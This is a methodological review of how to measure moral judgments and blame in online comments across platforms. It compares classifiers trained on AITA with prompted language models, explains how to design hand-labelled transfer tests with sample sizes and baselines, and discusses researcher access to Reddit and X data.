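A researcher who prompts a large language model to label text needs no training labels from AITA or any other community. Whether this solves the transfer problem depends on the question in the prompt. The researcher can ask which moral foundations a text appeals to, which verdict a commenter is giving, or who was at fault in a story. To answer the last question, the model has to apply its own moral standard, which may differ from the target platform's as much as AITA's does.

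### Prompting or fine-tuning for moral foundations

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* compares five language models from 2024 and 2025 with DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and concludes that fine-tuning remains superior to prompting. This holds when DeBERTa is trained on the platform where it is tested. The study also tests DeBERTa trained on a different platform, the only fine-tuned option for someone with no labels from the target platform. The table shows the published F1 scores averaged over five foundations. The last row, calculated from the published error rates, shows the score for flagging every text.

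| Model | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on the same platform | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa trained on the other platform | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, detailed prompt | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed prompt | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Flagging every text | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Prompting Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked almost as well as using the DeBERTa model trained on the other platform. GPT-4o-mini mostly scored below the floor. Its labels were still somewhat informative. With the simple prompt, it flagged 52% of the Reddit comments about care and 14% of the rest. But it missed far too many comments to give usable counts.

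DeBERTa's F1 scores may overstate how well it would work on a new platform. For authority on Reddit, the published recall is 0.64 and the published share of missed comments is 0.14, but the two must add up to 1 at any single cut-off. The F1 scores therefore probably come from a cut-off chosen to make F1 high, which can't be done without labels from the target platform. Naranbat and colleagues' Twitter-trained model averaged an F1 of only 0.07 on Reddit, but its cut-off may have been badly placed.

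Smaller language models did worse. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) tested Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, two 2024 models added in a later revision. A label counted only if at least half the annotators had chosen it, whereas one annotator was enough in *The Moral Gap*. The best prompt reached an average F1 of 0.24 over seven labels, even with five worked examples. Fine-tuned BERT reached 0.47, and a fine-tuned Llama reached 0.38.

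Trager and colleagues also trained BERT on Twitter and tested it on Reddit, where it scored 0.43 on care and 0.31 on authority. With the best prompts, a small language model scored 0.44 on care and 0.25 on authority, so it offered little or no advantage over a classifier trained on another platform.

### Why *MoVa* favours prompting

*MoVa* reports that a simple prompt generalises better than fine-tuned models. Its tests mainly used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. On Reddit comments, asking about all five foundations at once, instead of each in a separate prompt, raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity (another name for purity). Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning made no significant difference.

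They suspected that the answer for one foundation helps the model with the others. To test this, they went back to separate prompts but included the model's earlier answers for the other four foundations. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the combined prompt.

These gains don't contradict *The Moral Gap*, whose prompts apparently already asked about all the foundations together. *MoVa* also acknowledges that Mformer, an earlier model by the same researchers, still does better on the kinds of text it was trained on.

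On four new collections, the *MoVa* prompt had the best AUC in 12 of 20 comparisons, which included a GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 30,000 of Mformer's training texts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on only 50 or 300 of those texts often made it perform worse on the new collections.

However, those collections contain the same kinds of rules, short scenarios and debate arguments that the CHARM researchers used, not ordinary social media conversation. *The Moral Gap* tested transfer between Twitter and Reddit, which is closer to what a researcher studying a new platform would do. It also compared F1 scores, which matters because a prompt with a higher AUC can still give poor counts.

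### A prompt sets the cut-off too

A prompted model usually outputs only yes or no, so the researcher has no cut-off to adjust. The wording of the prompt also affects how often the model outputs yes.

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* shows how strong this effect can be. Annotators found moral content in about 57% of its Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 62% with the simple prompt and 90% with the detailed prompt, which pushed it to find more. (These shares follow from the published precision, recall and false positive rates.) F1 fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so a researcher who compared prompts by F1 alone would have had little reason to avoid the detailed one.

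The standard for a correct answer matters as much. Skorski and Landowska (2025) retested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collections in *Beyond Human Judgment*, this time without treating any single annotator's label as the truth. They used the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate how often each annotator misses each foundation, and then how likely each text is to express that foundation.

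| Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit | Missed, if any annotator's mark counts | Missed, with estimated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% |

Judged against the estimated labels, the human annotators missed 41% to 57% of the comments that expressed a moral foundation, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked above most of them. But Skorski and Landowska included the model as another annotator when they estimated those labels. Each comment had only three or four human annotators, so the model's answers considerably influenced the labels it was tested against. Still, an independent expert agreed with the models in most of a selection of disputed cases, which suggests that the human annotators had missed some moral content.

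Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority in one comment where no annotator had marked any foundation. The commenter scolded someone for waiting a week to report a stolen cat and said the delay was "pushing ESH", a partial verdict that appears in neither set of labels.

False alarms would be the bigger worry on an ordinary platform. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 15% of the Reddit comments that weren't about care. If its error rates stayed the same on a site where 5% of comments were about care, it would flag 19% of all comments.

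### Asking what a comment says

A researcher can replace a comment classifier by asking a large language model whether a commenter blames a particular person, clears them or does neither. Unlike Judge-BERT, this method specifies who is being judged and has a label for comments that judge nobody.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested a similar task. Besides the two people who sorted language models' free-text advice into five verdicts, they used GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. On 59 pieces of advice, the model agreed with one person 48% of the time and with the other 56%, while the two people agreed with each other 68% of the time. It was much readier to find no verdict at all, choosing that answer for 40% of the texts, compared with 15–19% for the people.

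When the only question was whether the advice blamed the narrator, the model agreed with the two people at least as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 to 0.90, against 0.76). This is a good sign for measuring blame, but it doesn't show that the model can tell advice that clears someone from advice that judges nobody, because the two-way question presumably counts both as "not blamed". Advice from language models also probably contains less sarcasm, slang and abuse than forum replies.

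The model's own verdict on a story could still affect how it labels an ambiguous reply. If a commenter writes only "talk to her before you decide anything" and the prompt includes the whole story, the model might label the comment with the verdict it would have given the story.

### Asking who was at fault

A prompted model can also judge the story itself, in place of a post classifier. Russo and colleagues tested ten models, mostly from 2024. The average gap between a model's share of "acceptable" judgments and the human share ranged from about 25 percentage points for the best models to 34 for the worst.

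These figures are for a temperature of 1, a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs. At a temperature of 0, where a model gives mostly the same answer each time, every model's gap was 3 to 12 points larger. Someone who asks each question once, as most people labelling a large dataset would, gets a single answer, which doesn't show how divided a community might be. Telling the models to answer as AITA members of particular ages and genders didn't improve on the best plain prompts.

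The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than the commenters did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of the commenters'. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 6% of the commenters'. A model that cites autonomy this often would presumably be a poor match for a community that puts family duty first.

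The researchers then reduced the gap to 8 points, from 22 for a panel of models, by giving the model a short list of values to weigh for each judgment. They drew the values at random, favoring those that AITA commenters mentioned more often on that topic. Lists based on the standard moral foundations brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from varying the model's instructions.

On the most divided stories, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5. This is surprisingly small because the dataset averages only 32 judgments per story. If a model with exactly the right probabilities answered 32 times, it would still miss an even split by about 7 points on average, by chance. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The method also takes its values from AITA commenters, so it again depends on a source community. Using it for another forum would require collecting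 that forum's own explanations.

### Are the models too lenient?

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, had five models from 2025 judge 847 popular AITA posts with clear verdicts. The models' majority verdict cleared the poster in 36% of the posts where AITA had blamed them, and blamed the poster in 10% of those where AITA had not. Li and colleagues call this systematic leniency.

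With these error rates, the models would report too little blame wherever more than about 22% of posters were at fault, and too much wherever fewer were. AITA blamed the poster in 54% of this collection, far more than in the forum as a whole. If 16% were at fault, as in the human consensus used for *SocialGaze*, the models would report 19%. This may partly explain why *SocialGaze* found models too harsh while other studies found them too lenient. Because the bias depends on how many posters are at fault, adding a constant to the reported share of blame can't correct it.

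The models' agreement with AITA may be inflated. Reddit is a common source of training data, and these posts date from 2018 to 2025, so the models may have been trained on many of the stories and their verdicts. Russo and colleagues reduced this risk by using recent, rewritten posts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025. A model that has memorized AITA threads would do worse on a platform whose threads were not in its training data. It may also have learned some of AITA's standards without being fine-tuned on them.

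### The same conflict in different words

People on another platform will tell their stories differently, and nobody will have chosen the model's instructions to suit those stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both kinds of change using 2,939 AITA stories and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote the stories while keeping the conflict the same. They tested the changes in procedure on a smaller sample, and the rates for those changes come from 100 stories in their original wording.

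| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, just asking again | 8.3% |
| One trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or counts against the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person without AITA's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
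| Story only, with no instructions | 55.0% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. These rates count any change among five verdicts. About 55% of the changes after a retelling were between blaming and not blaming the narrator, so roughly 13% of verdicts changed if only those two classes are counted.

The first-person retelling most resembles a change of platform, since someone still tells their own story but no longer asks "AITA?". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the changes in verdicts to narrative perspective. But they also changed the answer options to fit the retellings, replacing AITA's tags with labels for who was at fault. Changes in procedure alone changed more than a fifth of verdicts, so the new labels may account for part of the effect.

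In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. A platform where people mostly post to complain about others would contain far more self-defence than AITA, so a model could report more wrongdoing there just because of how people present themselves.

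With no instructions, the models mostly gave supportive advice. In a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. GPT-4.1-mini sorted these answers and tended to find no verdict, which probably exaggerates the drop. Still, researchers comparing two platforms have to use exactly the same prompt and model version for both.

Models that write out their reasoning first weren't much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the same experiments.

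Current models may depend less on the wording of a question than the 2025 models did. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures several ways in which a model's moral judgments can lean toward "yes" or "no". For Claude Opus 5, one of these biases was 0.32 in size with reasoning turned off and 0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting, where it could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's biases were at most about 0.10 without reasoning and 0.03 at a high reasoning setting.

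More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, though. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which tested whether models could detect moralising language in different kinds of text, the two weakest models were the most consistent across prompts. A model could also give the same verdict every time and still disagree with the community it is supposed to represent.

### The same conflict in another language

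Li and colleagues also translated their 847 posts into Chinese. On posts where AITA had blamed the poster, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 gave over 20% fewer at-fault verdicts in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed little.

A model that judges a Chinese story usually reasons in Chinese too, so this comparison can't show whether the story's language or the reasoning language matters. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They gave nine models, mostly from 2025, the stories in either language and told them to write their reasoning in either language. They added 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgment.

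| Average change in the share of at-fault verdicts | AITA stories | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Story in the other language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Reasoning in the other language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

Individual verdicts changed more often than these averages suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The share of verdicts that changed was at most 16% to 37%, depending on the model. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict went against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

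The cause could be something other than different moral norms. The prompt told models to act as "a native Chinese speaker", which may have led them to play a role, and their reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English. When the researchers asked the models to answer in Chinese while applying English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The models also kept nearly the same order of priorities in both languages and mostly became more lenient, which would be easier to correct than a change in values.

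A researcher labelling a Chinese forum therefore has to choose which language the model reasons in, and that choice affects the results. The study can't show which choice is right, because its human labels for the Chinese dilemmas come from the "right" answers to multiple-choice questions, not from the votes of a Chinese online community. Chinese readers didn't judge the translated AITA stories either, so the more lenient verdicts may be closer to or further from the ones they would have given.

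## How should transfer to a new platform be tested?

Testing a classifier on a new platform requires hand-labelled text from that platform. This applies both to classifiers fine-tuned on AITA and to prompted language models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people on X (formerly Twitter) blame someone who posts about a conflict in their own life, and plans to run a comment classifier like Judge-BERT on the replies.

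### Deciding what counts as blame

The researcher first writes the question for the labellers, such as "Does this reply express the view that the author of the post did something wrong in this conflict?" The possible answers are "blames the author", "clears the author" and "no judgment of the author". Most replies on X probably make no judgment of the author.

The labellers also need rules for awkward cases. "He sounds awful" clears the author on AITA, but on X it may only express sympathy. "Just apologise" hints at blame. An insult about the author's profile picture has nothing to do with the conflict. Some of these cases have no obvious right answer, so the researcher should settle the rules before seeing the classifier's output, to avoid deciding doubtful cases in its favour. A trial run on about 100 replies, which the researcher then excludes from the test, will reveal most of the problems.

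Judge-BERT has only two labels, so the researcher should score it twice. The first score should cover all replies, with "no judgment" counted as not blaming, to show how the classifier would perform in the actual study. The second should cover only replies that judge the author. If the second score is good and the first is poor, the classifier can still distinguish blame from support, and the researcher mainly needs a way to filter out replies that judge nobody.

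### Who should label the replies?

People who use the platform should do at least some of the labelling, because outsiders can miss what a reply means. On X, users mock a post's author by replying with just the word "ratio", predicting that their reply will get more likes than the post. Someone who doesn't use X might label that reply "no judgment".

The researcher could recruit members who often reply to this kind of post and have three of them independently label each reply, shown with the original post. The majority label then counts as correct. Outside annotators could label a few hundred of the same replies. If their labels match the members' labels, later studies can rely on outsiders, who are easier to recruit.

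Even members' labels show only how a reply comes across to readers. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which readers perceived more outrage in social media posts than the writers reported feeling.

### How many replies to label

Recall usually determines the size of the sample, because only replies that truly express blame help to measure it. The number of blaming replies needed is

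n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected recall, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall near 0.8 and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or 246. If 5% of replies blame the author, the researcher has to label about 4,900 random replies to find that many. With three people labelling each reply for ten seconds, this takes about 41 hours of work.

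The formula only works for independent replies, but replies to the same post tend to be alike. If the researcher took ten replies from each post and the labels within a post had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would have to be 1.9 times as large. Taking one reply per post avoids the increase.

Sampling by the classifier's score can reduce the work. In this invented example, the researcher has collected 100,000 replies, of which 5,000 blame the author, and labels 2,000 of them:

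| Classifier's score | Replies collected | Replies labelled | Blaming replies found | Weight of each | Estimated blaming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 11,600 | 400 | 138 | 29 | 4,002 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 800 | 72 | 12.5 | 900 |
| Low | 78,400 | 800 | 1 | 98 | 98 |

Each band's weight is the number of replies collected in it divided by the number labelled. The classifier flagged an estimated 4,002 of 5,000 blaming replies, so its recall is 0.80, again with a margin of about five points. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 0.65 (138 of 211).

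The same labels give an estimated blame rate of 5.0%, plus or minus 0.6 points. This estimate doesn't require the classifier to be accurate, so a researcher who only wants the overall rate may not need the classifier.

The number of labels saved depends on how well the scores rank the replies the classifier missed. Here, most of the missed replies have middling scores. If they were spread evenly over all the unflagged replies, the researcher would need about 4,500 labels, hardly fewer than with random sampling. The recall estimate is also sensitive to the low band, because each blaming reply found there counts as 98, so finding two instead of one would lower the estimate by 1.5 points.

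Labelling only the flagged replies would give the classifier's precision, 138 out of 400, but not its recall, because the blaming replies it missed are all among the unflagged ones. One of Chuai and colleagues' checks has this limit. They randomly chose 100 fact-checked posts on X and, for each one, read the reply that their outrage measure had scored highest. All 100 replies were aimed at the post or its author. This is good evidence about the targets of the highest-scoring replies, but it doesn't show how much outrage the measure missed.

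### What to compare the score with

An F1 of 0.48 could be good or bad, depending on how hard the task is. The researcher therefore needs several comparisons, shown here with invented numbers for a platform where 5% of replies blame the author:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not blaming" | – | 0 | 0 |
| Flagging every reply | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Classifier trained on AITA | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
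| Classifier trained on labelled X replies | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| One X user | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The AITA classifier has clearly learned something that works on X, since its F1 is far above that of either constant answer.

The AITA classifier scores 0.20 lower than the classifier trained on X replies. This gap is the performance lost by moving from AITA to X. The replies used to train the X classifier must be separate from those used to test it. The researcher should also try the AITA classifier with a new cut-off, again chosen on replies outside the test set.

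For the last row, a fourth X user labels some of the replies, and the researcher compares these labels with the majority label from the other three. The classifiers are scored against the same majority label, so the comparison is fair. If the fourth user scores only 0.75, a classifier that scores 0.70 does nearly as well as a person, and trying to raise its score to 0.90 makes little sense. A score well above 0.75 is possible, since a model can predict the majority better than a single person does, but it should prompt a check for leaks between the training and test data.

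Percentage agreement is a poor measure of how well people agree on a rare label, because two people who each flagged a random 5% of replies would still agree on about 90% of them.

### Errors that differ between groups

If the study compares groups, such as male and female authors, the researcher needs the error rate for each group, since unequal errors can create or hide a gap between the groups.

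When blame is rare, comparisons between groups depend more on the false positive rate than on recall. Suppose that 5% of replies to both men and women blame the author, but the classifier wrongly flags 11% of the other replies to men and 8% of those to women. The measured blame rate will be 2.9 percentage points higher for men, if recall is equal. A ten-point gap in recall would change the comparison by only half a point.

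With a random sample of about 1,600 replies to each group, a researcher would detect the three-point gap in false positives four times out of five. Detecting the ten-point gap in recall equally often would require about 290 blaming replies to each group, which take much more work to collect.

### Separating the stories from the standards

A post classifier needs a different test, because the correct label for a post depends on the community's standards. Suppose AITA members blame the poster in 25% of stories, while members of Mumsnet's "Am I being unreasonable?" board blame the poster in 50%. Mumsnet's posters may have behaved worse, or its members may judge more harshly. To find out, a researcher can have members of both communities judge stories from both.

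The table shows three invented results, as the share of stories in which most judges blame the poster:

| Stories from | Judges from | Only the stories differ | Only the standards differ | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITA | AITA | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AITA | Mumsnet | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Mumsnet | AITA | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Mumsnet | Mumsnet | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two forums' ordinary verdicts give only the first and last rows, which are the same in all three cases. The middle rows are needed to tell the explanations apart. In the last column, AITA's judges blame 15 percentage points more of the posters in Mumsnet's stories than in AITA's, which is the effect of the stories. Mumsnet's judges blame 10 percentage points more of the posters in Mumsnet's stories than AITA's judges do, which is the effect of the standards.

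The two groups may blame the poster equally often but in different stories. If each blames the poster in 25% of AITA's stories, they could disagree on up to half of them. So the researcher should also compare the verdicts story by story. Even two panels from the same forum will disagree on some close cases. If two AITA panels reach opposite verdicts on 12% of the stories, and an AITA panel and a Mumsnet panel of the same size do so on 30%, the extra 18 points are evidence of concept shift.

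The same verdicts can show why a classifier trained on AITA does worse on Mumsnet. Suppose its macro-F1 is 0.62 on AITA stories, 0.57 on Mumsnet stories judged by AITA members, and 0.50 on the same Mumsnet stories judged by Mumsnet members. The drop from 0.62 to 0.57 comes from unfamiliar stories, so training methods that use unlabelled Mumsnet text might help. The further drop to 0.50 comes from Mumsnet members' different standards, and the classifier would need Mumsnet verdicts to learn those.

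The design works only if the judges do the same task. They should answer the same neutral question, because "unreasonable" describes a milder fault than "asshole". The researcher should remove phrases that identify the forum, exclude judges who remember the story, and collect each verdict privately. Private verdicts exclude the influence of votes and earlier comments. A researcher who wants to predict the forum's official verdicts must therefore also compare the panels' answers with the official verdicts.

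With 100 stories from each forum, and 15 people from each community judging every story, the study would need 6,000 verdicts. Chen and colleagues' experiment resembles the top half of the table, except that its outside judges were paid participants rather than members of another forum.

### Comparing the words that classifiers rely on

A low score on its own doesn't reveal why a classifier fails. Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, developed a method called Tomea that compares the words that matter to classifiers trained in different domains. They tested it on moral foundations, using the seven topics of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. For any two topics, it works as follows:

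1. SHAP, a common technique for explaining a model's output, estimates how much each word in a tweet raises or lowers the probability of a label. It does this by comparing the classifier's output with and without the word, in combination with different sets of the tweet's other words.
2. Tomea adds up each word's effects over all the tweets in a topic and puts the totals on a standard scale, so that words from both topics are comparable.
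3. For each label, it takes the n words that occur in both topics and calculates √(Σ(a − b)²) ÷ n, where a and b are a word's impacts in the two topics.
4. It squares the distances for the ten virtues and vices, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives one distance between the topics.

The word lists can show whether a word is linked to a moral label equally strongly in different sets of tweets. "Treason" had an impact of 24.6 on the "betrayal" label in tweets about Black Lives Matter, but only 2.6 in tweets about All Lives Matter. "Equality" strongly indicated fairness in both.

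Liscio and colleagues also compared the distances with each classifier's macro-F1 on the other topics. The correlation was −0.79, so classifiers generally did better on topics that Tomea placed closer to their own.

Much of this result comes from two topics, the Baltimore protests and hate speech, whose tweets contain few moral labels. This leads to poor classifiers, low scores and large distances. Without those two topics, the correlation calculated from the published tables is about −0.3. The closest topic was the best source for one of the seven targets, although it was never more than five F1 points behind the best source. Each classifier had trained on the other six topics before specialising in its own, so the scores don't measure performance on topics it had never seen.

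Tomea requires a classifier trained on labels from the target platform, so it can't replace those labels. Once the researcher has them, testing the AITA classifier on them directly is a better way to find out how well it works. Tomea could then help explain the errors, for example by showing that "because" indicates blame on AITA but ordinary disagreement on X.

Before paying anyone to label X replies, the researcher can do a simpler check by running SHAP on the AITA classifier's output for those replies and listing the words that cause the most flags. If "girlfriend" is near the top, or if verdict phrases left in the training text have a large influence, those words are a likely source of errors.

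### Does the conclusion survive a change of classifier?

A researcher should also repeat the main analysis with a second classifier. Chuai and colleagues did this when they studied whether community notes, the user-written corrections that X displays under misleading posts, make replies angrier. Their data contained 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts, and the main analysis compared replies from the 16 hours before each note appeared with those from the 16 hours after.

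The first measure of outrage multiplied the probabilities of anger and disgust from a general emotion classifier. By this measure, outrage rose by 0.067 standard deviations, or 16%, after the note appeared (confidence interval 0.050 to 0.084). A classifier built to detect outrage gave the same estimate with a wider interval (0.041 to 0.092). A third classifier, for emotions that condemn others, gave 0.132, and word lists also showed an increase.

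This makes the result unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model. The classifiers could still share an error, such as counting rudeness as outrage. In replies that scored above average on the main measure, the most common adjectives were "stupid", "fake" and "dumb".

Their comparison was also easier than one between platforms because it used replies to the same posts on the same site, where a classifier's error rates probably stay about the same over a day or so. Constant error rates can't reverse the direction of a real change as long as the classifier does better than chance. Error rates on AITA and X may differ, so a comparison between them could get the direction of the difference wrong.

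For the study of blame on X, the second classifier should differ from the first as much as possible, because two BERT models trained on AITA would probably make many of the same mistakes. A large language model with a "no judgment" option would be a stronger check. If the two classifiers lead to opposite conclusions, the researcher should rely on the hand labels.

### Getting the data

Both Reddit and X have made it harder to collect posts. Researchers have usually downloaded Reddit data through its public API, an interface that lets programs request posts and comments. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit plans to refuse new requests for access after October 31, 2026, remove unregistered users from January 12, 2027, and end public access completely in March 2027. After that, researchers will need an agreement with Reddit or an app on its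 developer platform.

Reddit also has a programme for academics, and OpenMined is building its privacy tools. OpenMined's undated announcement, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports that dozens of researchers are in the trial and describes plans for an outside board to review requests. A test on X can avoid the problem by using published AITA data for training, but the comparison with Mumsnet would ideally use recent stories that few judges have read.

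Soon after Chuai and colleagues finished collecting data in 2023, X closed the free academic API they had used. X now charges for each post. At the listed price of $0.005 per post, which may change, the 100,000 replies in the example would cost $500, and a dataset as large as Chuai and colleagues' would cost about $11,000. Pay-as-you-go customers can currently download up to 3 million posts a month.

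The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July 2026 to provide this access free of charge and to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically from its website. X has six months to make the changes, followed by an independent audit. The rules are meant for research on risks to society, such as threats to elections, so a study of everyday quarrels might not qualify.

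The plan leaves important details open. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. X also didn't rule out blocking scrapers by technical means. Earlier in the year, Democracy Reporting International had to go to court to get data without quotas. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that a Berlin court granted it this access until June 30, for research on the Hungarian elections.

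Even with access, a random sample of the available posts may not represent what users saw. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around two elections, then looked for the same posts in the platforms' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49% of the posts. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

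Missing posts could affect a study of blame because the harshest replies may be the most likely to disappear. If 5% of replies blamed the author and a fifth of those disappeared before collection, while all the others remained, the researcher would find only about 4%. Labelling more of the surviving replies would not correct this, so the researcher should collect replies soon after people post them and check later which have disappeared.
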